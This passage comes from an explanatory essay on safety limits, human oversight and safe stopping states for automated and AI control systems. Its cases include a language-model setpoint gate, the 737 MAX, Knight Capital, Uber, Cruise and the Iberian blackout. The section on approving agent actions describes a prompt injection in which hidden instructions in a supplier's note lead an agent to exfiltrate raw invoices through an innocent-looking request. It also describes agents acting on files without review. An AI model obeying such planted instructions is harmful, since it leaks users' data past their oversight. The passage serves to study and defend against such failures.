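The gate limited this drift but didn't prevent or reverse it. The first few wrong targets passed because each one, held for 30 minutes, kept the column within all nine constraints. The danger came from the sequence of targets, which the gate never simulated. By the time the gate blocked a target, the last accepted one had also drifted, so the gate held the column at the wrong purity. In the runs Rosenthal checked, the column never returned to within 0.001 of the specification during the hour, with or without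 the gate.

Adding one sentence to the model's instructions eliminated the problem in the ten runs that Rosenthal repeated. The original instructions were to minimise the error, but they didn't make clear that "error" meant deviation from the original specification. None of the nine constraints caused the problem.

### A target on the edge of a limit

In a larger test of 200 runs, the gate intervened 590 times. Of these interventions, 534 occurred because a target was set exactly at a safety limit. The target purity of the top product was 0.99, and one of the nine constraints was that this purity must not exceed 0.99. After a disturbance, the predictive controller usually settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above the target, which was excellent control, but the gate treated this as a violation.

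At one low feed rate, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first step of all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended immediately. The language model had behaved well at this feed rate in earlier tests without the gate. At the feed rates where it behaved badly, the gate nearly always let the column keep running.

The 590 interventions had three outcomes:

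- In 318, the gate replaced a proposal that departed from the specification with the specification itself. Rosenthal counts these proposals as harmful.
- In 221, the gate blocked the specification and then applied it anyway, because it was also the last accepted target.
- In 51, there was no accepted target to use, and the run ended.

Rosenthal's conclusion that the gate corrected harmful proposals is fair, but the count of 318 corrections overstates how much the gate helped. Only 56 of the 590 interventions had any cause other than the purity limit at 0.99, so at least 262 of the 318 corrections resulted from that limit. The same limit often made the gate reject the correct target. Under normal feed conditions, in three of the five scenarios, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, which left the language model with almost no influence. Control did improve. After a 20 percent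 drop in the feed rate, for instance, the typical error fell from 0.198 to 0.061, compared with 0.021 for predictive control without a language model.

The 221 cases also show how this gate differs from the Simplex architecture, which always keeps a tested recovery available. Rosenthal's gate doesn't offer that guarantee because it simulates the proposal but not the fallback, so it can replace a rejected target with an identical one.

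Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit, though he has not yet tested this. A target of 0.989 would leave a margin of 0.001, which is more than the largest overshoot he measured after a disturbance.

Most of his predictions about the gate were wrong, even though he had the constraints, the simulator and the specification. He expected it to intervene mainly when the feed rate rose, and hardly at all under normal conditions. During the tests he also wrongly predicted which disturbances would push the purity over the limit. An engineer could have noticed on paper that the target and the limit were the same number, but the direction and size of the overshoot were much harder to foresee.

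These results come from one author, one simulated plant and mainly one language model. The gate also made its forecasts with the same simulator that served as the plant, so its equations were exact, although its forecasts left out future disturbances. At a real plant, the forecasts would be less accurate, so the gate would miss some violations and raise more false alarms.

### How much has been tested on real equipment

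*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) is a survey of language models in control systems, including robots, vehicles, factories and communication networks. Du and Chan report that most current evaluations of physical systems are run only in simulation and are "open-loop", meaning that the model's answers don't affect its later inputs. They also report that differences between simulation and reality often make results look better than they are.

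There are exceptions. Researchers have tested versions of GPT-4o as climate controllers in a greenhouse with live plants. Others have connected language models to drones, a voice-controlled robot arm and, in early experiments, cars on real roads. Companies and researchers also use language models to configure and diagnose communication networks, though the models work above the fast control loops. Du and Chan do not count the tests on physical equipment, and they describe much of the robotics work as demonstrations. A successful demonstration shows that a task is possible but reveals little about rare failures.

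Nosrati and colleagues describe many systems in which a language model helps design a controller rather than running the plant. In one example, a model chose the settings for a simulated controller whose overshoot had to stay below 20 percent. The actual overshoot was about 20 percent, which left no margin. They consider language models promising for tedious work such as tuning, but still unreliable for practical control design.

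Du and Chan also explain what a proof of stability would require. They treat the setpoint that a language model chooses as the ideal setpoint plus an error:

chosen setpoint = ideal setpoint + δ

If the controller below it responds to setpoints in a predictable way, a bounded error has a bounded effect:

change in command ≤ L × |δ|

Here L is a constant that depends on the controller. For the chemical reactor with a gain of 5 points per degree, L is 5, so a setpoint that is wrong by 2 °C moves the valve by 10 points. If the controller can also tolerate disturbances of that size, the reactor's temperature stays within a known distance of its target. But nobody has a general bound on δ, because a language model can be very wrong while appearing confident. Du and Chan regard this as the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and they found almost no proofs of stability for systems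 that include a language model.

When a model's output is a number, a limit on its authority can supply the missing bound on its error. If the reactor accepts only setpoints between 78 and 82 °C, and the ideal setpoint is in that range, the error cannot exceed 4 °C and the valve cannot be more than 20 points out. The designer doesn't need to know how the model reasons. This method doesn't work for an agent that writes commands as text, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a command is from the ideal one.

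### What can be written early

Designers can write many limits before a system runs because the facts they need come from the equipment and the task, such as how far a stabiliser may move before the elevator can no longer compensate, or how closely two sensors should agree. Checking each dimension of a limit, from range and rate to cumulative effect, would have exposed the gap in MCAS. Designers have to repeat the check whenever the controller gains authority, because a limit that was adequate when it could move the stabiliser 0.6 degrees may not be adequate at 2.5 degrees.

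Engineers often need trials to set a limit's exact value. Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance to his gate after rounding errors made it reject columns that were exactly on target. When Boeing flew its redesigned software, a warning light came on because the two flight control computers were receiving slightly different data. Boeing had to revise the software. Engineers can find such problems in simulators and test flights, before the system goes into service, if they check how often a limit blocks normal behaviour as well as how often it stops harm.

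Other limits depend on the particular controller. Rosenthal found by running DeepSeek that it mistook a disturbed purity value for a new target, which nobody could have predicted from the model's weights. A different model may misread a different instruction, so the tests have to be repeated with each new model, even if the plant and its constraints stay the same. Long service reveals more, including what repair shops do to sensors and how operators adapt to false alarms.

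It is still unclear what share of serious accidents could have been prevented only by limits that nobody could have written in advance. To estimate it, investigators could give engineers the design documents of systems that later had accidents, without telling them what happened, and ask them to write the limits. The investigators could then count how many of the accidents those limits would have prevented, and how much normal operation they would have blocked. Teams that deploy new agents could also record in advance where they expect each limit to act, as Rosenthal did, and publish the cases where they were wrong. Supporters of human or AI supervision would need to show that their supervisors catch the harms that remain after engineers have written the obvious limits. Rosenthal's experiment cannot test that, because the only check on the language model's judgement was a fixed set of rules.

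## Can a person intervene in time?

The crews of both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had switches that could override MCAS, but neither crew saved the aircraft. Supporters of human decision-making count such controls as a safeguard. Engineers who prefer automatic limits reply that a person's authority is worth only what that person can notice, understand and do before harm occurs. A simple test compares the time a person needs with the time available:

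time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Both times in the comparison start when the fault begins. The time to decide includes working out what is wrong, and the time to act includes waiting for the process to respond.

Suppose the waterworks agent adds too little chlorine to the water, which then spends 30 minutes in the tank. An alarm at the pump alerts the operator after two minutes. The operator investigates for ten minutes and takes one more to close the outlet, so the outlet is shut after 13 minutes, before any under-chlorinated water leaves. If the only chlorine sensor is at the tank's outlet, the first warning comes after 30 minutes, when the water is already leaving and the same operator is too late to prevent it.

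### The four-second assumption

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) discusses an assumption about pilots that came from FAA guidance for test flights. The guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to start responding. MCAS tilted the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move the stabiliser by

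4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

On this reasoning, a pilot could easily correct such a small movement.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found no studies that supported allowing pilots four seconds to respond to a malfunction, one to recognise it and three to react. The FAA wrote the guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight are not expecting one. The three-second reaction time dates from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they did not have to show that one second was long enough.

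The studies that JATR did find suggest that four seconds is too short. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. JATR casts serious doubt on the four-second figure, but it doesn't give typical times from these studies that could replace it.

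A few seconds made a large difference with MCAS, because a pilot who took ten seconds to react at low speed would have faced the full 2.5 degrees of its first command. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* adds that Boeing and the FAA had considered pilots' reactions only at a rate of 0.20 degrees a second, or 0.8 degrees after four seconds. JATR recommended that manufacturers justify the response time they assume for each failure, given everything else happening in the cockpit.

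### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, had much longer than four seconds but still could not stop a faulty trading program in time. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

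Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had no way to stop when an order was complete.

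In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring anyone to check. On 1 August, this happened:

1. From 8:01, some early orders caused an internal system to send automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
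2. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.
3. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly work out where the position came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged behind when trading was heavy.
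4. Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.
5. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

The router had made over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

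Knight received a message that named both the router and the old code 89 minutes before the market opened, but nobody was responsible for reading it. After the opening, senior staff noticed the problem quickly but could not diagnose it. A standing instruction to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards would have removed most of the time spent deciding what to do. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such incidents and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

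### Limits that act before the trade

Knight also lacked automatic limits that would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The internal account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block orders. Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop trading automatically.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders outside set limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. Orders are checked before they reach the market, so blocking them doesn't depend on a person reacting in time.

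Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. A hypothetical automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. A check that compared incoming and outgoing orders could have stopped it sooner, when it first tried to trade more shares than customers had ordered. People would still have had to choose the limit and decide when to resume trading, but they could have taken hours over either decision.

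The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, so having a rule was not enough. In 2011 Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is the kind of question a hazard analysis starts with. The SEC announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

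### Watching a car that drives itself

Monitoring is harder when the automation nearly always works. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

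| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a video |
| 5.6 seconds | The automated system detects the woman but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for one second |
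| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take control. When the delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, because they had programmed it not to if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. That left an attentive operator between about two and four seconds to notice the woman and start braking, depending on whether the operator could see her before the end of the curve. An operator who took the full four seconds that aviation guidance allows would have braked too late to stop. These figures come from a reconstruction, so they show the time available, not how quickly real operators respond.

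The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The research that the NTSB cites, from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, shows that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making the car more reliable can make its operator worse at noticing when it fails.

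In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts the NTSB's point about vigilance but argues that it should not have named the operator as the probable cause, because 72 routine completions of the route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. This repeats the "moral crumple zone" objection. The operator still chose to stream a video, and Uber's policy forbade using a phone. But a safety plan that relies on operators watching through thousands of uneventful hours has to allow for some of them making that choice.

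### Why monitoring is so difficult

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that alarms must do the routine monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. The Tempe operator was about 19 minutes into her trip, so the half-hour limit does not explain that crash by itself.

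Bainbridge also described a contradiction in asking a person to check an automated decision. A company automates the decision because a computer can make it faster and with more information than a person can. The person checking it therefore cannot repeat the calculation in time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Three other effects lengthen the times in the test:

- **Detection takes longer** because automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller keeps opening the valve further and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The operator may notice nothing until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise.
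- **Decisions take longer** because a supervisor has not been following the process closely. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds cannot do this.
- **Actions take longer** because skills fade without practice. A formerly skilled operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.

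*The ironies of automation*, a review from about 30 years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these problems remained.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

If an agent must wait for approval before each action, a person has time to intervene. But this prevents harm only if the person refuses harmful actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people judge such requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, a request that looks normal on its own.

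Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
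| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The new arrangement may have helped further, but compared with the full log, its adjusted effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds per change, the waterworks operator would need about 110 minutes to check an hour's 200 changes.

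In one respect, the test probably makes human approval look more effective than it is. Half the requests were unsafe, whereas in ordinary use hardly any are, and people are worse at detecting rare failures. But the volunteers were judging invented requests, and people may take more care with their own files and money.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better if they decide in advance what it may do. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. The third group set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing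 information, deleting things and reading private data.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. In the group with rules, 148 of 245 such actions (about 60 percent) went ahead, compared with roughly 40 percent under individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead. Yan found no reliable saving in time once the time spent writing rules was included.

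Reports from real use show that many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without any prompt, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. People are more likely to report trouble than success, so these counts do not show how often approval fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

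### Fewer decisions, more time and practice

Supporters of human authority reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs. These supporters would give people fewer decisions, better information, more time and regular practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their safety measures would work without it. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew overcame the same MCAS fault, which no automatic system on that aircraft would have done.

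There is reasonably good evidence that giving people better information helps, since unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the worst and best displays. The evidence that giving them fewer decisions helps is mixed. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced 720 requests to three that needed a person, but OpenAI's figures do not show how well people judged those three. Yan's standing rules also reduced the number of decisions, but protection got worse.

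Giving people more time to intervene is often the most promising change for software. If an agent's delete command moves files to a holding area for seven days, the time to harm increases from almost nothing to a week. Limiting how many orders a router may send each minute would give its operators longer to diagnose a fault. This doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending someone a password, so those need approval first.

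Training can help people handle failures they have practised. Bainbridge recommended frequent sessions on realistic simulators for responses that must be fast, and training in general strategies for unforeseen faults. She observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get little practice at work.

After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators per car, gave them at least 30 hours of instruction and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it gave no measurements of whether operators noticed hazards sooner. The evidence for Uber's software changes is more direct. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised system braked more than four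 seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman without help from an operator.

### Which loops are slow enough

The line Bainbridge drew between manual and automatic responses still works well. A person can shut down a process by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that becomes dangerous within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

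By this standard, a person can supervise the heating of an office building or the chlorine in a half-hour tank, if an alarm goes off early and somebody is there to hear it. A person cannot be the main protection against a router that makes 1,500 trades a second. Cars and aircraft are often in between. People do save them, but designers should measure how often a person responds in time before relying on it. The speed of the fault matters more than the speed of normal operation, because a trading program that places one order a day can still send a ruinous order in a fraction of a second.

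Unannounced drills could settle many of the cases in between. A company could introduce a harmless fault after weeks of normal operation and measure the time until the operator's action takes effect. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If the process becomes dangerous after 30 seconds, and most operators respond within 8 seconds but one in 20 takes 40, engineers can use 0.05 as the operator's probability of failure on demand in a risk calculation.

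Researchers need to test human approval of agents' actions with harmful requests that are as rare as they are in practice. If one request in 200 is unsafe, they would need 24,000 decisions to observe 120 on unsafe requests, the number Hossain and colleagues had for each display. A laboratory study of that size would be expensive, but companies that already use agents could plant test requests that look unsafe but would do no harm if approved, and record how many their staff reject in the first week and after six months.

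## Is there always a safe way to stop?

Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to any failure that becomes dangerous within seconds, and most automatic responses stop something. A trip closes a valve, a veto withholds a command, and a revoked permission stops an agent from acting. These measures protect people only if the system is safe once it has stopped. Security engineers tend to treat refusal as the safe default, but control engineers are more doubtful because they work with processes like the batch reactor, which overheated when its computer held everything still.

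### Presses, aircraft and power stations

A factory press has a passive safe state. If a worker's hand breaks a light beam in front of it, the press cuts its own power and a brake stops the moving part. It can then stay stopped for a year without anyone measuring or controlling anything.

An aircraft in flight has to keep acting. It can circle in clear air, but only with working controls and only until the fuel runs low. The right response to a problem also changes with the phase of flight. Early in a take-off, at 50 knots for example, pilots can deal with an engine failure by braking. Beyond a certain speed, the remaining runway is too short to stop on, so they have to take off on the other engine and come back to land. A rule to stop whenever an engine fails could therefore be fatal at a speed such as 160 knots.

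A power station can usually disconnect from the grid without harm to itself, but the rest of the grid then has to make up for the lost power. Servers can have the same problem. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and each one shuts down above 120 to avoid damage. If one fails, the other nine handle about 111 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to handle 125 each, so they all shut down to protect themselves and the website goes offline.

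### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Too much insulin can make the wearer unconscious or kill them. Too little for many hours lets acids build up in the blood, which can also kill. Stopping the pump is therefore safe only for a while, and the insulin already in the body keeps working for hours afterward.

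Designers can combine three measures:

- **Dosing limits** cap the rate of delivery and the total amount of insulin that is still active.
- **Suspension** stops delivery when glucose is low or falling towards a low level, and ends after a set time or when glucose recovers.
- **Return to a preset rate** replaces the controller's decisions with a steady dose, chosen in advance for that person, when sensor readings are missing or implausible.

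The limit on the total matters because a cap on the rate can still allow an overdose. In a hypothetical case, a wearer's glucose stays at 150 milligrams per decilitre on 1 unit of insulin an hour and falls by 50 for each extra unit. The sensor starts to read too high, so the controller delivers its maximum of 2 units an hour for two hours. The 2 extra units eventually bring glucose down to 50, which is dangerously low. If the controller could add only 1 extra unit in any four hours, glucose would fall to 100, which is normal.

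The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers such devices. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the guidance defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A device in fallback mode can therefore keep acting, for example by dosing at a preset rate. But the definition covers only faults that the device detects. The hypothetical sensor above showed no sign of a fault, so the dosing limits had to protect the wearer during what looked like normal operation.

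### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she was severely injured.

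Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first crash. After the impact, the woman dropped out of view of the taxi's laser-based object detection. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

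This taxi had already stopped when its software made it pull over, wrongly treating that as safer than staying still. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, because other traffic may hit a car that stops in its lane, but a car that moves may also drag a person, and that harm cannot be undone. Staying put unnecessarily blocks a lane and may cause another collision, but the car can still move once somebody has looked underneath. A car that cannot locate what it has just hit should therefore normally stay where it is, with exceptions such as when it has stopped on a railway crossing.

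Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". The car had stopped successfully, and the defect was in how the software selected its next action.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E calls it the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage.

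The voltage in each part of a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment attached to it. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. The power lines it had been feeding also carried less current, which raised the voltage further.

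Half an hour before the grid's rapid collapse, operators dealt with oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. This worked but also raised the voltage, though not beyond its limits.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off plants supplying 355 MW |
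| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces supplying 928 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate the first event's effect on the voltage by assuming that each megawatt of output came with about 0.2 units of reactive absorption. On that assumption, the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 units. The Granada trip removed another 165.

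A plant that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, but many of these plants disconnected too early. Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) grid may run at up to 435 kV, and *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that the voltage stayed below that limit until 12:33:18. It was 417.9 kV when the Granada trip occurred. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that some plants had set their thresholds lower than the rules allowed and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Other trips may have been justified. Albustami and Taha note that a plant's protective relay measures voltage on the plant's side of the connection, which can differ from the grid's. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the 928 MW group.

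Whether such trips spread depends on how much each one raises the voltage for the other plants. Suppose five plants disconnect at 420, 422, 424, 426 and 428 kV, and a small disturbance raises the voltage from 419 to 420 kV, so the first plant disconnects. If each disconnection adds 3 kV, the voltage rises to 423 kV, the second plant disconnects, and the other three soon follow. If each adds only 1 kV, the voltage settles at 421 kV and four plants stay connected.

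Another protective system then made the overvoltage worse. As power stations dropped out, the grid's frequency fell, and automatic load shedding cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The load shedding worked as designed, but customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage up again. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, so the load shedding was at most an aggravating factor.

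The early disconnections drove the collapse, but they were not the only cause. Conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than required. Spain also had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage. Operators had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends automatic switching for the coils and checks that plants do not disconnect during brief spikes. Staying connected during these spikes means each plant accepts slightly more risk to its own equipment to protect the whole grid.

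### A migration stopped at the midpoint

Software agents also make changes that are dangerous to leave half finished. Suppose an online marketplace wants to convert a million stored prices from dollars to cents. It gives an agent access to the database to multiply each price by 100, but the agent's password expires halfway through.

A $20 lamp in the first half of the table now has a price of 2,000. If the website still reads prices as dollars, it charges $2,000 for the lamp. If staff switch the website to cents, a $20 lamp in the second half costs 20 cents. Running the conversion again from the start would multiply the prices in the first half by 100 a second time. Staff can't tell which prices have been converted by looking at the numbers, because 2,000 could be a converted $20 lamp or an unconverted $2,000 sofa. They could restore the backup from 02:00, but if it is now 14:00 and the marketplace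 takes 300 orders an hour, they would lose 3,600 orders.

For a small table, the agent could make the whole change in one transaction, which the database undoes automatically if anything interrupts it. On a large, busy table, a long transaction can block other work for too long, so engineers often proceed in stages:

1. The agent adds an empty column for prices in cents and leaves the dollar column alone.
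2. The website keeps reading dollars but writes every price change to both columns.
3. The agent fills the new column in 100 batches of 10,000 and records each completed batch.
4. A separate program compares the two columns.
5. The website reads the new column for 1 percent of visitors, and later for everyone.
6. After a month, a person approves the deletion of the dollar column.

If the password now expires after batch 50, customers notice nothing. Staff can give the agent a new password and continue from batch 51, or delete the new column and abandon the project. They can also reverse step 5, as long as the website still writes to both columns. If it stopped, the dollar prices would gradually go out of date, and step 5 would become irreversible without anyone having decided that it should.

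An interruption can also leave the agent unsure whether its last command took effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that repeating a command is safe only if there is evidence that it did not run, if running it twice has the same effect as once, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. Repeating batch 50 is safe because the agent calculates the cents from the unchanged dollar column each time, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

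The 1 percent stage limits the damage from a mistake but may not reveal it. If the marketplace takes 5,000 orders a day, about 50 use the new prices. A fault that affects one order in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of appearing among those 50 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

### What an agent can take back

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, separates three things a designer may want to undo: what the agent has stored, a task it has partly completed, and an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. It found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

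*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of an agent's conversation does not undo the files it wrote or the requests it sent. Conversely, if staff restore the files but not the conversation, the agent still has a record of completing work that no longer exists, so its process model is wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and the conversation together and keeps a note of the failed attempt so that the agent can avoid repeating it.

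For tasks that involve several systems, developers have adapted an idea from 1987 called a saga, in which every step has a compensating action. If step 4 fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps 3, 2 and 1. These actions don't always restore everything. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime. Some systems write the compensating actions only after the task has begun. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out the recovery sequence beforehand and shows it to whoever approves the action, so they can see whether recovery is possible.

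Where there is no safe way to stop, an agent can delay actions that are hard to undo. It puts emails, payments and orders in an outbox, and a separate program checks the whole batch before releasing them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which such a holding stage reduced irreversible mistakes. Like the seven-day holding area for deleted files, the outbox gives people more time to intervene.

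### Planning for a stop in every phase

Designers should name a safe state for each phase of an operation, because one for the whole system will usually be wrong at some point. For the price migration, the plan could look like this:

| Phase | If the agent stops | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying prices | The website continues with dollars | May write only to the new column |
| Switching visitors | The website returns to dollars | May switch 1 percent, and needs approval for more |
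| Deleting the dollar column | There may be no complete way back | May not delete it, only request deletion |

The agent's authority shrinks as its actions become harder to undo. Under the same principle, an agent could begin an irreversible step only if its permission lasts long enough to finish it, and a separate credential would be kept ready for reversing the work.

Designers also have to test the way into the safe state. Power Magazine reports that after the Iberian blackout, several attempts to independently restart parts of the Spanish grid failed, and engineers had to restore power to those regions from their neighbours. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years. Backups need more frequent tests. Suppose a backup system breaks without anyone noticing once every two years on average. A yearly test then leaves a 25 percent chance that the backup fails when somebody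 needs it (0.5 × 1 ÷ 2), using the earlier approximation for hidden faults in safety sensors. A monthly test reduces this to about 2 percent.

### How the five views answer

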